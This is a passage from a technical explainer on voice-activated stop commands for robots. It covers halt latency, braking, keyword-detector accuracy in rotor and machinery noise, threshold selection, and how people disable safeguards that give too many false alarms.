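because its average speed while braking is half its initial speed. After the end of the word, the robot travels 0.5 × (0.223 + 0.15) = 0.19 metres on the fast path and 0.5 × (2.92 + 0.15) = 1.54 metres on the model path. On both paths it has already covered another 20 centimetres while the person was speaking.

The fast path halts the robot 2.7 seconds sooner, which shortens its travel by about 1.35 metres. The largest controllable delay in the fast path is the decision rule, which adds 10 centimetres of travel, while the neural network's computation adds less than 2 millimetres.

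Several of these numbers could differ considerably on a real robot. If the model path had the biped's apparent shortcut for stop commands, its total time, measured from the end of the word, would fall to 2.02 seconds. If it used one of the online models that Bajrami and colleagues tested, the total could exceed 6 seconds. The budget holds only if the halt takes effect at once and cancels any queued movements.

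The wheelchair arm's 210 milliseconds is well below the budget's 0.52 seconds. Since the measurement includes braking, the arm must brake in much less than 0.3 seconds, and its detector may use a quicker decision rule than the drone's. A heavier machine might take closer to the budgeted time.

### Braking

Better speech software can't shorten the time a robot needs to slow down. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) timed this on a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. The stop signal came from a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who steps through, so there was no speech to recognise. Their figures for detecting the person, processing the signal and sending it to the robot add up to between 65 and 120 milliseconds. The robot then took another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop.

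The G1 is slow to stop because its software has to bring it to a stable stance first; cutting the power would make it fall. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stop. Ding and colleagues also interrupted the wireless link twelve times, and each time the robot came to a stable standstill after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

The budget includes 0.3 seconds for braking, the shortest of their braking times. With the longest, 1.0 seconds, the fast path would take 1.22 seconds from the end of the word and the model path 3.92. The fast path would still save 2.7 seconds, but it would be about three times as fast as the model path instead of six. On a robot that brakes slowly, engineers may gain more from better brakes or a lower speed than from a faster detector.

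Halving the robot's speed halves the distance it covers during the delay and, at the same deceleration, cuts its braking distance to a quarter. In the budget, slowing from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second would shorten the distance travelled after the word from 19 to about 7 centimetres on the fast path, and from 154 to about 75 centimetres on the model path.

For planning safe distances, Ding and colleagues use a more cautious formula:

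d_stop = v × t_response + d_decel.

The calculation assumes that the robot moves at full speed for the entire response time, including the time spent stopping, and then adds the braking distance. With the worst-case response time of 1.1 seconds, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would need 55 centimetres plus the braking distance. The trigger is a light beam, so this figure includes no time for anyone to speak.

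Some robots also delay the halt on purpose. *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) used a keyword detector to interrupt a two-armed robot, which put down whatever it was holding before it stopped moving. This avoids dropped bottles, and an arm holding a full cup might also do better to slow down gently. But a person who says "stop" because the arm is pressing against them would have to wait for the robot to finish another movement. A designer could keep the slower halt for "pause" and make "stop" immediate.

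### Can the detector fire sooner?

A detector can respond earlier if it requires less evidence, but it then makes more mistakes. Jose, Wang and colleagues at Amazon studied this trade-off for voice assistants in *Latency Control for Keyword Spotting* (2022), using the wake word "Amazon". They measured latency from the end of the word, so a negative latency meant that the detector had fired before the speaker finished.

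They started from max-pooling loss, which trains on the highest-scoring moment and so tends to delay detection. It produced their most accurate detector but also the slowest. The existing remedy, a limit on the delay, requires someone, or some software, to mark the end of the word in every recording. Jose and colleagues found a way to do without those marks. Their software sometimes trains on the evaluation just before the peak:

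t = max(t_peak − β, 0),

where t_peak is the evaluation with the highest score, and β is 1 with probability b and otherwise 0. Raising b rewards the network more often for being confident one step earlier.

Jose and colleagues trained six detectors on about 20,000 hours of audio, with values of b from 0 to 1, and tested them on another 1,400 hours. As b increased, detection came earlier and accuracy fell. At b = 0.33, the detector was about as accurate as one trained in the conventional way on marked recordings. At b = 1, in an example they plotted, the score peaked before the speaker had finished saying "Amazon". At equal latency, their method produced 25% fewer false alarms than the earlier remedy. They report accuracy only relative to other detectors, so a robot designer can't work out from these results how many extra false stops per hour a given speed-up would cause.

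The method would probably gain less for "stop". A listener who has heard "Amaz-" can guess the rest, but "sto-" could also begin "stock", and the final consonant separates them. Assuming that consonant takes a tenth of a second, a detector that fired before it would save 5 centimetres of travel at 0.5 metres per second, but would also halt the robot on similar words.

Changing the decision rule is a simpler option. The drone's software could evaluate the audio every 50 milliseconds instead of every 100, which would roughly halve the time needed for two hops to agree. The computer could handle this, since the detector would still run only about 6% of the time. However, successive windows would share 95% of their audio instead of 90%, so a sound that wrongly triggers one would be more likely to trigger both. Dropping the agreement rule would save about 100 milliseconds, but a single high average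 could then halt the robot. Either change might be worthwhile for an arm near someone's face, where a tenth of a second matters and a needless halt does little harm, but an abrupt false stop could itself be hazardous on a drone or a walking robot.

### How quickly do people say "stop"?

All of these delays begin when somebody speaks, but people may first take seconds to decide that something is wrong. The *Mirror Eyes* experiment gives some idea of how long. Krüger and colleagues asked 33 participants to give a robot simple instructions, such as putting a red bottle on a white plate, and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. By design, the robot picked up the wrong object in some trials and took the right object to the wrong plate in others.

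When the robot went for the wrong object, participants said "stop" on average 4.7 or 5.5 seconds after the software had started the action, depending on how the robot's eyes looked. Individual times ranged from 2.4 to 12.7 seconds. These times include a period before the robot had done anything visibly wrong, so they are longer than the participants' reaction times. But they show that people often let the robot continue for several seconds, even when they had been told to watch for errors and knew which word to say.

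The difference between the two averages came from the robot's face, a screen with a pair of animated eyes. In the faster condition, each eye also showed a small mirror image of the object or place that the robot was attending to, so people could see what it was about to do. Stops for wrong objects came nearly 0.9 seconds sooner as a result. Replacing the industrial arm's transcript search with the wheelchair arm's detector would save 1.2 seconds, if both figures carried over to the same robot. Making a robot's intentions easier to read may therefore save almost as much time as making its stop detector faster.

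Many participants could apparently have spoken even sooner. Krüger and colleagues observed that most people in the mirrored condition seemed to notice when the robot looked at the wrong plate, but hesitated until its arm began to move toward it. They suggest that people would interrupt earlier with more practice. People may also have waited because putting a bottle on the wrong plate would do no harm. Someone who sees a metal gripper approaching their eye would presumably react much faster, so the system's own delay would make up a larger share of the total. The experiment did not test that situation.

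A faster detector prevents a collision that a slower one would allow only if the arm would reach the person after the faster robot halts but before the slower one does. If one robot halts 0.21 seconds after the end of the word and another halts after 1.41 seconds, only the first stops in time when the arm is one second from the person. Both stop in time when it is two seconds away, and neither does when it is a tenth of a second away. It is unknown how often real accidents fall into that 1.2-second window. They could do so quite often for an arm that regularly works within a few centimetres of someone's face. A person watching a robot from across the room will usually have time to spare or will notice the problem too late for either system. Moving slowly near people helps in every case, because it gives them more time to notice and speak before the arm reaches them.

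## How often does it miss a stop or halt for nothing in noise?

When rotor noise is as strong as the speaker's voice, a well-trained detector catches about 85% of spoken commands and fires by mistake about once an hour. Lin and colleagues measured this by mixing recorded words with recorded drone noise. The detector does much worse when the rotors drown out the speaker, or when other people and sounds are nearby. On wheeled robots, legged robots and factory arms, researchers have mostly measured transcription or noise removal rather than detection of a single word, so their results are less direct evidence of how well a stop-word detector would work.

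### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that a detector gets right. López-Espejo and colleagues show its flaw by comparing two detectors on ten words, two of which are keywords. The first detector finds one of the keywords and fires wrongly on one of the other words, while the second never fires. Both get eight of the ten words right, an accuracy of 80%, although the second is useless.

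The problem is worse on a robot, where the keyword is much rarer. In an hour, the drone's detector evaluates 36,000 windows of audio. If somebody says "stop" once in that hour, about six of them will contain the whole word. A detector that never fired would be wrong about only those six, so its accuracy would be 99.98%.

Two separate measures avoid this:

hit rate = keywords detected / keywords spoken

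false alarms per hour = wrong detections / hours of audio without a keyword

False alarms per hour are also more informative than the percentage of short clips that trigger the detector. One version of the drone's detector labelled 2.8% of pure-noise clips as commands. On continuous noise it produced about one false alarm per hour, compared with the roughly 100 that 2.8% of an hour's 3,600 one-second clips would suggest. A clip test normally accepts whichever class scores highest, while the live detector needs high scores for several hops in a row. Another version labelled 6.9% of pure-noise clips as commands, about two and a half times as many, but produced nearly eight times as many false alarms per hour.

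Picovoice, a wake-word vendor, advises buyers to ask for a detector's miss rate at a fixed number of false alarms per hour, such as one. It gives an example of two invented products that a salesperson could call "99% accurate". One misses 1% of wake words and fires by mistake five times an hour, while the other misses 10% and fires by mistake once every ten hours. Picovoice has a product to sell, but Lin and colleagues compare their detectors in the same way.

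False alarms are rare, so measuring them takes a lot of audio. Picovoice recommends at least ten hours, and Lin and colleagues used 4.4. If false alarms occur at random, a detector with none in 4.4 hours could still have a true rate of up to about 0.7 per hour (at 95% confidence). The developers of openWakeWord, the software behind the wheelchair arm's detector, tested an early release on about 5.5 hours of dinner-party recordings and aimed for fewer than 0.5 false alarms per hour. By the same calculation, a test with no false alarms would only show a rate below about 0.54 per hour, so the recordings are slightly too short to confirm the target.

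The openWakeWord developers aim to miss fewer than 5% of wake words. They calculate that a user would then fail twice in a row only once in 400 attempts. This assumes that the two attempts are independent, which is doubtful because noise that masks the first "stop" will often mask the second.

### Trading misses against false alarms

Each threshold gives a detector one hit rate and one number of false alarms per hour. At a low threshold, the detector catches mumbled and partly obscured words but also fires on noises that resemble them. Raising the threshold reduces both hits and false alarms. Lin and colleagues ran their detector at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and plotted the hit rate against false alarms per hour. Researchers call the resulting curve a receiver operating characteristic curve, or a detection error trade-off curve if it shows misses instead of hits.

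Lowering a detector's threshold lets it catch more stop words but also causes more false alarms. Better training or better microphones can let it catch more words at the same false-alarm rate. Two detectors are therefore hard to compare unless their false-alarm rates are the same.

In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) built a detector for the phrase "Hey Snips" from an existing speech recogniser, then made a smaller version of it. For each version, they used one set of recordings to choose the threshold with the fewest misses at no more than 0.5 false alarms per hour, and another set to test it. The full version missed 4.5% of the phrases with 0.47 false alarms per hour, and the smaller one missed 6.7% with 0.26. These figures don't settle which is better, because raising the full version's threshold to reduce its false alarms to 0.26 per hour would also make it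 miss more phrases.

Speech researchers usually treat false alarms as the more serious error. A voice assistant that wakes by mistake may send a private conversation to a company's servers. López-Espejo and colleagues describe a combined score,

1 − (miss rate + β × false-alarm rate),

where the false-alarm rate is the share of non-keywords that trigger the detector and β can be as high as 999.9. With that value, firing on one non-keyword in a thousand costs as much as missing every keyword. A detector that ranks highest by this score could be a poor choice for a robot arm, where a miss can injure someone.

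### Rotor noise from an unfamiliar drone

Lin and colleagues used 8.8 hours of noise from two small drones, one for training and the other for testing. The microphones were 25 or 50 centimetres from the rotors, and the drones ran at two throttle levels. The researchers mixed words from Warden's recordings into the test noise at signal-to-noise ratios from −15 to 20 decibels. The table shows how often the larger of their two main networks labelled single-word clips correctly, without any special treatment of the noise.

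| Noise used in training | No noise | 10 dB | 0 dB | −10 dB | Noise-only clips labelled as commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 80.0% | 61.2% | 23.3% | 100% |
| General background noise | 96.0% | 89.8% | 82.6% | 53.3% | 43.1% |
| Rotors of the other drone | 96.7% | 94.6% | 89.6% | 69.9% | 3.6% |

The accuracy of the network trained on clean speech falls from 98% to 61% when the noise is as strong as the voice, and its false alarms would keep sending the drone commands as long as it hovered. Training with general background noise helps, but training with rotor noise helps far more, even though that noise comes from a different drone. An engineer using a keyword spotter with a published accuracy of 98% therefore has little idea how it will perform next to a motor.

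For the continuous test, Lin and colleagues played the detector 4.4 hours of speech-free noise from the test drone to count false alarms. They then inserted a command every three seconds to count hits. They compared several ways of presenting the noise to the network:

| What the network receives | False alarms per hour at a threshold of 0.7 | Hit rate at −10 dB | Hit rate at 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
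| Spectrogram only | 0.8 | about 52% | 84.2% |
| Spectrogram minus the noise estimate | 7.7 | about 47% | 75.3% |
| Spectrogram and the noise estimate | 1.0 | 59.7% | 85.5% |

The hit rates are for thresholds that allow one false alarm per hour. With both the spectrogram and the noise estimate, the detector missed about one command in eleven at 5 dB (it caught 91.1%), one in seven at 0 dB and two in five at −10 dB. These rates are averages over ten command words, and Lin and colleagues give no separate figure for "stop".

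Adding the noise estimate helps mainly when the noise is much stronger than the voice. At 0 dB, its advantage over the plain spectrogram is only 1.3 percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs.

### Why subtracting the noise causes false alarms

The noise estimate N contains one level for each frequency band. Subtraction combines it with the spectrogram X into a single grid,

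max(X − N, 0),

with all levels in decibels. Suppose that one band has a level of 62 against a noise estimate of 60, and another has 32 against 30. Subtraction turns both into 2, so the network can't tell a flicker in loud rotor noise from a faint sound in a quiet band. A window of pure noise can then look much like a window with a faint word in it, and the detector fires more often. To get back to one false alarm per hour, the designer has to raise the threshold, which costs more hits than the subtraction gained.

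When the network receives X and N as separate grids, its input includes both 62 and 60, so it can learn that a difference of 2 in that band is usually insignificant. The version in the table also subtracts the average noise level from both grids. If someone turns up the microphone by 10 decibels, X, N and this average all rise by 10, so the input stays the same. Without such a correction, a change of up to 20 decibels in the microphone signal lowered the smaller network's score by 27 percentage points at 0 dB.

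Lost loudness information may not fully explain the false alarms, because the version with the average removed also discards the overall loudness and still has few false alarms. The network may therefore benefit from how the noise is spread across the bands rather than from its total loudness.

Both methods are less accurate while the estimate is out of date. When the throttle changed just before a command, their accuracy on clips fell by 9 to 16 percentage points at 0 and −5 dB until the estimate caught up. The detector that used only the spectrogram was unaffected. The drop in accuracy could matter a great deal for stopping, because people may be most likely to shout when a machine suddenly speeds up. Lin and colleagues suggest resetting the estimate when the noise level jumps.

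### How loud is the voice at the microphone?

The results at 0 and 5 dB may be too favourable for a drone. Lin and colleagues note that in real recordings from microphones on drones, human sounds had signal-to-noise ratios between −57 and −2.5 dB. At −57 dB, the noise has about 500,000 times the power of the voice. The lowest ratio with a published hit rate is −10 dB, where the best versions catch about 60% of commands. On clips at −15 dB, the version that receives the noise estimate labels only 52% correctly. A person standing a few metres from a hovering drone would therefore probably have to repeat "stop" several times, come closer or shout.

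The tests also leave out some effects of real flight. People speak louder and pronounce words differently in noise, and the propellers blow air at anyone nearby. Lin and colleagues replayed a set of recordings through the detector on the drone's own computer, where it made the same decisions as on their PC. This confirms that the software works on that hardware, but not that it detects a person's voice during a flight.

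A microphone near the speaker's mouth gives a far better voice-to-noise ratio. In open air, sound falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a microphone 10 centimetres from the mouth receives the voice about 26 decibels louder than one two metres away. In *Sound Source Localization for Human-Robot Interaction in Outdoor Environments* (2025), the operator of an outdoor ground vehicle wears such a microphone and presses a button to talk. The signal then has to cross a radio link, which Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid. Someone who can't use their hands also couldn't press the talk button, and anyone who can press it could press a stop button instead. A headset that is always on would suit the wheelchair user better.

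### Other sounds and other people

Rotor noise is fairly steady, and the network has heard similar noise in training. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested it on two hours of recordings in which a loudspeaker played other sounds beside a running drone. These were either environmental sounds, such as knocks, footsteps, alarms, traffic and crying, or people reading books aloud.

Before Lin and colleagues added everyday sounds and overlapping words to the negative training examples, every version of the detector fired about 25 to 50 times per hour on the environmental sounds and more than 100 times per hour near speech. Most fired about once an hour on rotor noise alone. The table shows the rates before and after the change.

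| Version | Firings per hour, environmental sounds | Firings per hour, nearby speech | Hit rate at 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network, spectrogram only | 27 → 15 | 143 → 66 | 82.8% → 88.7% |
| Larger network, with noise estimate | 42 → 27 | 132 → 98 | 86.1% → 85.2% |
| Smaller network, with noise estimate | 29 → 13 | 119 → 51 | 85.4% → 78.2% |

The added negatives roughly halved the firings for two of these versions and changed which one looks best. With them, the plain spectrogram had the highest hit rate at 0 dB, 88.7%, and no false alarms on rotor noise. An engineer who expects moderate noise might therefore gain more from collecting varied training sounds than from adding a noise estimate. The smaller network lost seven percentage points, perhaps because it has less capacity to learn all the distinctions at once.

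The columns of this table are for different thresholds. The firing rates are for a threshold of 0.7, while the hit rates are for whatever threshold allows one false alarm per hour on rotor noise alone. To reach one false alarm per hour with environmental sounds as well, a designer would have to raise the threshold, possibly by a lot, and the hit rate would drop by an amount Lin and colleagues don't report. The figure of 85% at one false alarm per hour therefore applies to a drone in an otherwise quiet place.

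These firing rates overstate the false alarms to expect from a detector that listens only for "stop", because they cover all ten command words. If the words shared the false alarms equally, "stop" would account for about one to four per hour on environmental sounds, depending on the version. The real share could be higher or lower, since a knock or a hiss may resemble some words more than others. The low end of this range matches the one false detection per hour of microWakeWord's "stop" model, though the recordings and thresholds differ. Some of the firings near speech were correct detections, because the readings contained some of the command words, which include very common ones such as "on" and "up". However, "stop" in somebody else's conversation would still cause a false stop.

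False alarms can also increase once a system leaves the laboratory. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Agnostic Multitask Whisper Training*, report that false alarms rose substantially when they deployed software that listens for calls for help. They blame noise from the microphones and different surroundings. An engineer should therefore measure false alarms with the robot's own microphone, in the kind of room where it will work.

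### What several microphones recover

Two microphones a few centimetres apart receive the same sound at slightly different times, and the difference depends on the sound's direction. **Beamforming** uses this difference to delay and add the signals so that sound from a chosen direction lines up and gets stronger, while other sound partly cancels. **Adaptive noise cancellation** learns the noise's pattern across the microphones and removes sound that matches it.

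In *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025), Saladukha, Koriabkin and colleagues tested both at Yandex on a smart speaker with seven microphones. In a soundproofed room, one loudspeaker played the keyword and another played noise from a kitchen, a street, a vacuum cleaner or a television, or one of two kinds of artificial hiss. The table shows the share of keywords that the detector missed.

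| Signal-to-noise ratio | One microphone | Beamforming | Noise cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 26.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| −15 dB | 71.2% | 13.5% | 2.8% |
| −20 dB | 95.3% | 59.8% | 16.8% |
| −25 dB | 100% | 92.9% | 67.1% |

With noise cancellation, the detector missed fewer words at −20 dB than with one microphone at −10 dB, a gain of more than 10 dB. The test favoured both methods because all the noise came from one loudspeaker. A drone has several rotors around its microphone, and a robot's motor noise travels through its frame as well as the air. The beamforming results are also a best case, because Saladukha and colleagues always used the direction that gave the highest detector score.

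The gains were much smaller on recordings from people's homes, where the noise is often weaker. Saladukha and colleagues set every detector to 0.1 false alarms per hour and tested them on 50,000 recordings. Noise cancellation alone made the detector worse, since it missed 8.8% of keywords, compared with 7.5% with one microphone.

This happens because the noise canceller treats whatever it heard more than a second before the keyword as noise. If the user was already talking, it learns to suppress the user's voice. When someone shouts "No, no, not there, stop!", the canceller could therefore be suppressing their voice by the time they say "stop".

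Saladukha and colleagues got the best result by giving the detector both the original and the cleaned signal. A small extra network calculates a weight α for each signal i and each frequency band j, and the detector receives the weighted sum

z*_j = Σ_i α_ij z_ij.

The weights for each band add up to 1, so the network can give more weight to the cleaned signal in heavy noise and to the original when cancellation has damaged the voice. This reduced misses to 5.5%, while doubling the size of the one-microphone network only reduced them to 7.0%. The detector needed about a sixth more computing time, not counting the noise canceller. As with the drone, the network did better when it received the original sound alongside the information about the noise.

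### Motors, footsteps and machinery

Most research on ground robot noise measures the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. This rate shows how much speech a recognizer still transcribes correctly in the noise, but it doesn't convert into a miss rate for "stop".

In *Ego-noise reduction of a mobile robot using noise spatial covariance matrix learning* (2023), Lagacé, Ferland and Grondin recorded a small wheeled robot driving at up to 0.4 metres per second in three rooms. They separately recorded speech played at conversational volume from a loudspeaker one to three metres away, then mixed it with the robot's noise. The average signal-to-noise ratio was −2.7 to 1.6 decibels, far better than on a drone. The word error rate with one microphone was still 62% to 90%, compared with 9% to 15% for the speech alone.

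Their remedy uses 16 microphones and a 90-second recording of the robot's own noise. The software divides the recording into half-second pieces and stores how the microphone signals in each piece relate to one another. While the robot drives, the software finds the stored piece that best matches the current sound and uses it to suppress the noise. The word error rate fell to between 25% and 36%, and the signal-to-noise ratio rose by about 10 decibels. If the drone detector's hit rates carried over to this robot, that gain would raise them from about 85% to more than 91%.

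However, the software could delay a "stop" by up to 0.7 seconds, because it waits for half a second of audio and then takes another 0.2 seconds to process it on a laptop. That is more than three times the wheelchair arm's delay from the end of the word to the halt. Shorter pieces of audio would reduce the wait but might make the matching less reliable.

Lagacé and colleagues also ran a program that recognises types of sound on the same recordings. It identified screams almost perfectly in the untreated noise, which suggests that detecting one sound is easier than producing a transcript. Telling "stop" from "top" is harder than recognising a scream, so the difficulty of a stop-word detector's task probably lies between that of recognising screams and that of transcribing speech.

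Legged robots make less steady noise. *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition* (Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues, 2026) lists footsteps, rattling joints and motors as its main sources. The sound of each footstep also depends on the floor and the gait, so the researchers argue that one general noise model can't remove it well. Their software learns from recordings of the particular robot walking. The drone's method of estimating noise would probably work badly on a legged robot, because it takes a low value from the past two seconds. It would mostly measure the quieter moments between steps and leave out the impacts.

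*Lend me an Ear* (Turcotte and Grondin, 2026) tested a robot arm with 16 microphones fixed to it against factory noise from outside the robot, using recordings of six noises, including a drill, a vacuum pump and compressed air. When the arm moved some of its microphones towards the speaker, the word error rate at −5 dB was 17%, compared with 35% to 39% for microphones in fixed positions on the arm. The speaker was a loudspeaker with a printed face, and the arm stood still during recording, so there was no motor noise. Moving closer is also the wrong response to someone who wants the arm to stop, so the result is more useful as evidence for putting a microphone near the user from the start.

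Gupta, Mamodiya and Al-Gburi (2025), in *Speech Recognition-Based Wireless Control System for Mobile Robotics*, tested a small rover that takes five commands, including "stop", through a phone. In simulated industrial noise of 85 decibels, ordinary keyword matching recognised 76% of commands. A second method, which also accepts words that sound similar or fit the context, recognised 84%. But their software also lowers the confidence required for a match from 0.8 to 0.6 as noise rises, and they don't report false alarms per hour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the lower threshold rather than a better detector.

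### Television and the robot's own voice

A television can drown out a user's "stop" and can also play the word itself. Saladukha and colleagues tested television as one of six noises but published only the combined results. Noise cancellation should work better on a television than on most household sounds, because a television stays in one place and is usually on for much longer than a second before anyone speaks. Speech from someone in the room is harder to cancel, because that person moves around and may be the one who needs the robot to stop.

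Small tests of robots in such noise have gone well but are weak evidence. In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023), a robot's speech recogniser caught "stop robot" ten times out of ten, both in quiet and with background noise like that of a busy restaurant. The test used only one speaker, and a system that missed one command in four would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. The published results don't include a count of false stops, although one would expect background conversation to cause them.

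The robot's own voice is probably louder at its microphone than the user's, because the loudspeaker is only centimetres away. The robot's voice could completely hide a user's "stop", and if it said a sentence such as "I will stop at the table", it could halt itself. Pineda and colleagues' software ignored the microphone while the robot talked, but this also shuts out the user's "stop".

An acoustic echo canceller is a better solution in principle. The software has the exact signal the robot is playing, so it can estimate how the loudspeaker and the room change that signal and subtract the result from the microphone signal. The outdoor ground vehicle uses the same technique to estimate noise, by subtracting the operator's known speech from the sound at the vehicle. Cancellation is rarely perfect, particularly when a cheap loudspeaker distorts the sound or the robot moves and changes the echoes.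 A designer can make the remaining errors less harmful by writing the robot's replies without the word "stop" and by keeping the robot quiet while it moves near a person.

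## How should the threshold be set?

A designer should keep lowering the threshold as long as the benefit of catching more stop commands outweighs the harm of more false halts. Near a person's body, missing a stop command can do so much more harm than halting needlessly that it may make sense to halt when the chance of a real command is only about 1%. People's patience limits how low the threshold can go, because they may switch off a detector that keeps halting the robot for no reason.

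### Weighing the two errors

Suppose a sound might have been "stop", and let p be the probability that somebody really asked the robot to stop. If the robot halts, the halt is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it keeps moving, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Halting is the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false stop, the robot should halt whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. At that threshold, the designer accepts 100 needless halts for each real stop caught.

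The ratio of 100 is a judgement, and it changes with the task. For an arm holding a cup near someone's face, 1,000 might be more appropriate, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%. For a robot across the room that is putting a bottle on the wrong plate, 10 may be enough, which raises the threshold to 9%. A robot could switch between these values as it approaches a person, but the stop would then depend on another sensor that can fail. The rule also assumes that a needless halt is only a nuisance, which may not be true of a walking robot in mid-stride.

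### Why a score of 0.7 does not mean 70%

The rule uses p, but the detector produces a score. The score would equal p only if the detector were calibrated, so that, for example, people had really asked for a stop in 70% of the moments with a score of 0.7.

A threshold chosen for one detector may not suit another. Lin and colleagues compared versions of a drone's stop-word detector at a threshold of 0.7. On the same rotor noise, the versions fired between 0.8 and 8.2 times an hour, depending on how the software prepared the spectrogram. Default thresholds also differ: microWakeWord's "stop" model uses 0.5, while the "Okay Nabu" model in ESPHome's documentation uses 0.97. The developer of microWakeWord tells users to re-tune any custom threshold whenever they install a new model.

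Calibration also holds only for the mix of sounds used to establish it. Lin and colleagues balanced their training data so that "stop" made up about one example in twelve. In real use it is far rarer. On an eight-hour day with two real stops, the drone's detector would evaluate 288,000 windows, and about 12 of them would contain the whole word, or one in 24,000. In principle, a designer can correct for this:

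odds of a real stop = odds from the score × (odds in use / odds in training).

For a score of 0.7, this gives (0.7/0.3) × (1/24,000) / (1/11) ≈ 0.001, so p would be about 0.1%.

That is probably far too low. The formula assumes that other sounds are as easy to mistake for the stop word in use as in training, but the training examples were mostly other spoken words, while a hovering drone's microphone picks up mostly rotor noise. The detector also waits for several high scores in a row before firing. In the continuous test, it fired about once an hour at this threshold, and at that rate roughly one halt in six would be real on such a day. Neither the raw score nor a calculated correction can safely replace measured error rates.

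Even a calibrated score would give only the probability that somebody said the stop word. If somebody says "don't stop", that probability is nearly 1, although nobody wants the robot to halt.

In practice, a designer can skip p and compare whole thresholds. If people need λ stops per hour, the detector has a hit rate R and it produces F false alarms per hour, the cost per hour is

λ × (1 − R) × C_miss + F × C_false.

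With two stop commands in eight hours, λ is 0.25 per hour. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false stop, one more false stop per hour is worth accepting if it raises the hit rate by more than four percentage points.

*Elementary, My Dear Watson* describes two ways to choose a threshold without assigning a numerical weight to each kind of error. The designer can look for the highest hit rate within a limit on false alarms, or for the fewest false alarms at a required hit rate. Either way, the designer chooses the threshold on one set of recordings and keeps it fixed for the final test, because a threshold tuned on the test recordings would look better than it is. For an arm that works close to people, it is better to start from a required hit rate.

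### How many halts are real?

The same three quantities give the share of halts that somebody actually asked for:

share of real halts = λR / (λR + F).

If a robot runs for eight hours a day and people need to stop it twice in that time, a detector with a 90% hit rate catches an average of 1.8 of those stops per day.

| False alarms per hour | False stops in 8 hours | Real stops caught | Share of halts that are real |
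|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 1 | 8 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 69% |

The rows describe different detectors, since raising the threshold of a single one would also lower its hit rate.

The drone's detector in rotor noise and microWakeWord's "stop" model at dinner parties each produced roughly one false alarm per hour. At that rate, about four halts in five would be needless. The share of real halts also falls as the robot improves, because people need to stop it less often. If they need to stop it only twice in a 40-hour week, the same detector produces 40 false stops for every 1.8 real ones, so only 4% of halts are real.

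With two stops a day and a cost ratio of 100, this detector would still be better than none by the cost rule, and would remain so up to 22 false alarms per hour, or one every two to three minutes. Hardly anyone would keep using a robot that stopped that often. The rule goes wrong because it weights every false stop equally, when the twentieth in an hour may lead someone to turn the detector off.

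### What people do about needless halts

Factory safety researchers have studied for decades how workers disable guards, light barriers and other safeguards. For *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the German accident insurers (DGUV) surveyed 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022 about the machines in their companies. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27% of machines, 17% temporarily and 10% permanently. About a quarter knew of a resulting accident. These are estimates from people who chose to answer, but an earlier German study also suggests that tampering is common. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports expert estimates that workers in metalworking had tampered with 14% of protective devices permanently and 23% temporarily.

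People usually bypass a safeguard because it slows or blocks their work. False alarms are one such obstacle, though there is less direct evidence about them. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) uses a list of incentives from earlier research, one of which is false alarms, trips and restarts. Safety practitioners applied the list to 18 machines in four Quebec plants and did not select that item for any of them. However, most of the safeguards were fences and interlocked guards, which rarely have false alarms in the way a detector does. The plants also had a robot cell with an emergency-stop function, and the practitioners rated the probability of bypassing it during programming as high. Their reasons included that using it was extra work and that it was easy to disable.

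Mining is a closer comparison, because proximity detectors there automatically halt a machine when a worker comes too near. Swanson's *Task Technology Fit Assessment for Mobile Proximity Detection* lists the death of a mineworker who had disabled such a system, and separately cites industry concern that nuisance trips encourage the wrong behaviour. For robots in homes, smoke alarms may be a better guide. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements*, which followed a large rollout in Cape Town, found that cooking often set off the alarms, that residents gradually stopped reacting and that many households removed them.

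Disabling the detector can easily cancel the benefit of a low threshold. A detector that catches 95% of stops while on, but is off a quarter of the time, catches about 71% overall, fewer than one that catches 85% and stays on.

People can also leave a safeguard on but stop taking it seriously. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this usually happens. Designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid misses, most alarms turn out to be false, and operators respond more slowly or less often. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports that studies found 80% to 99% of hospital alarms to be false or clinically insignificant, and that staff silence, disable or ignore them. The robot with one false alarm per hour would already be in that range, since 82% of its halts would be false.

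A stop-word detector can halt the robot on its own, but a person has to release it afterwards. After eight needless halts in a day, a caregiver may press "resume" without looking up, even if the next halt is needed.

In the German survey, only 15% of respondents reported that people often or permanently defeat protective devices such as light barriers and pressure mats, compared with 45% for movable guards. DGUV attributes the difference to these devices getting in the way less. A stop-word detector that rarely fires by mistake is similarly unobtrusive, so people may be less likely to defeat it.

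ESPHome saves whether each model is on or off and restores that state after a restart, so a "stop" model that somebody switched off would stay off. Developers can mark a model as internal, which prevents users from switching it off in Home Assistant. On a robot, it might be wiser to let users pause the model for a few minutes and have it turn back on automatically, since people who can't pause a nuisance may find a way to remove it permanently.

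### Listening only while the robot moves

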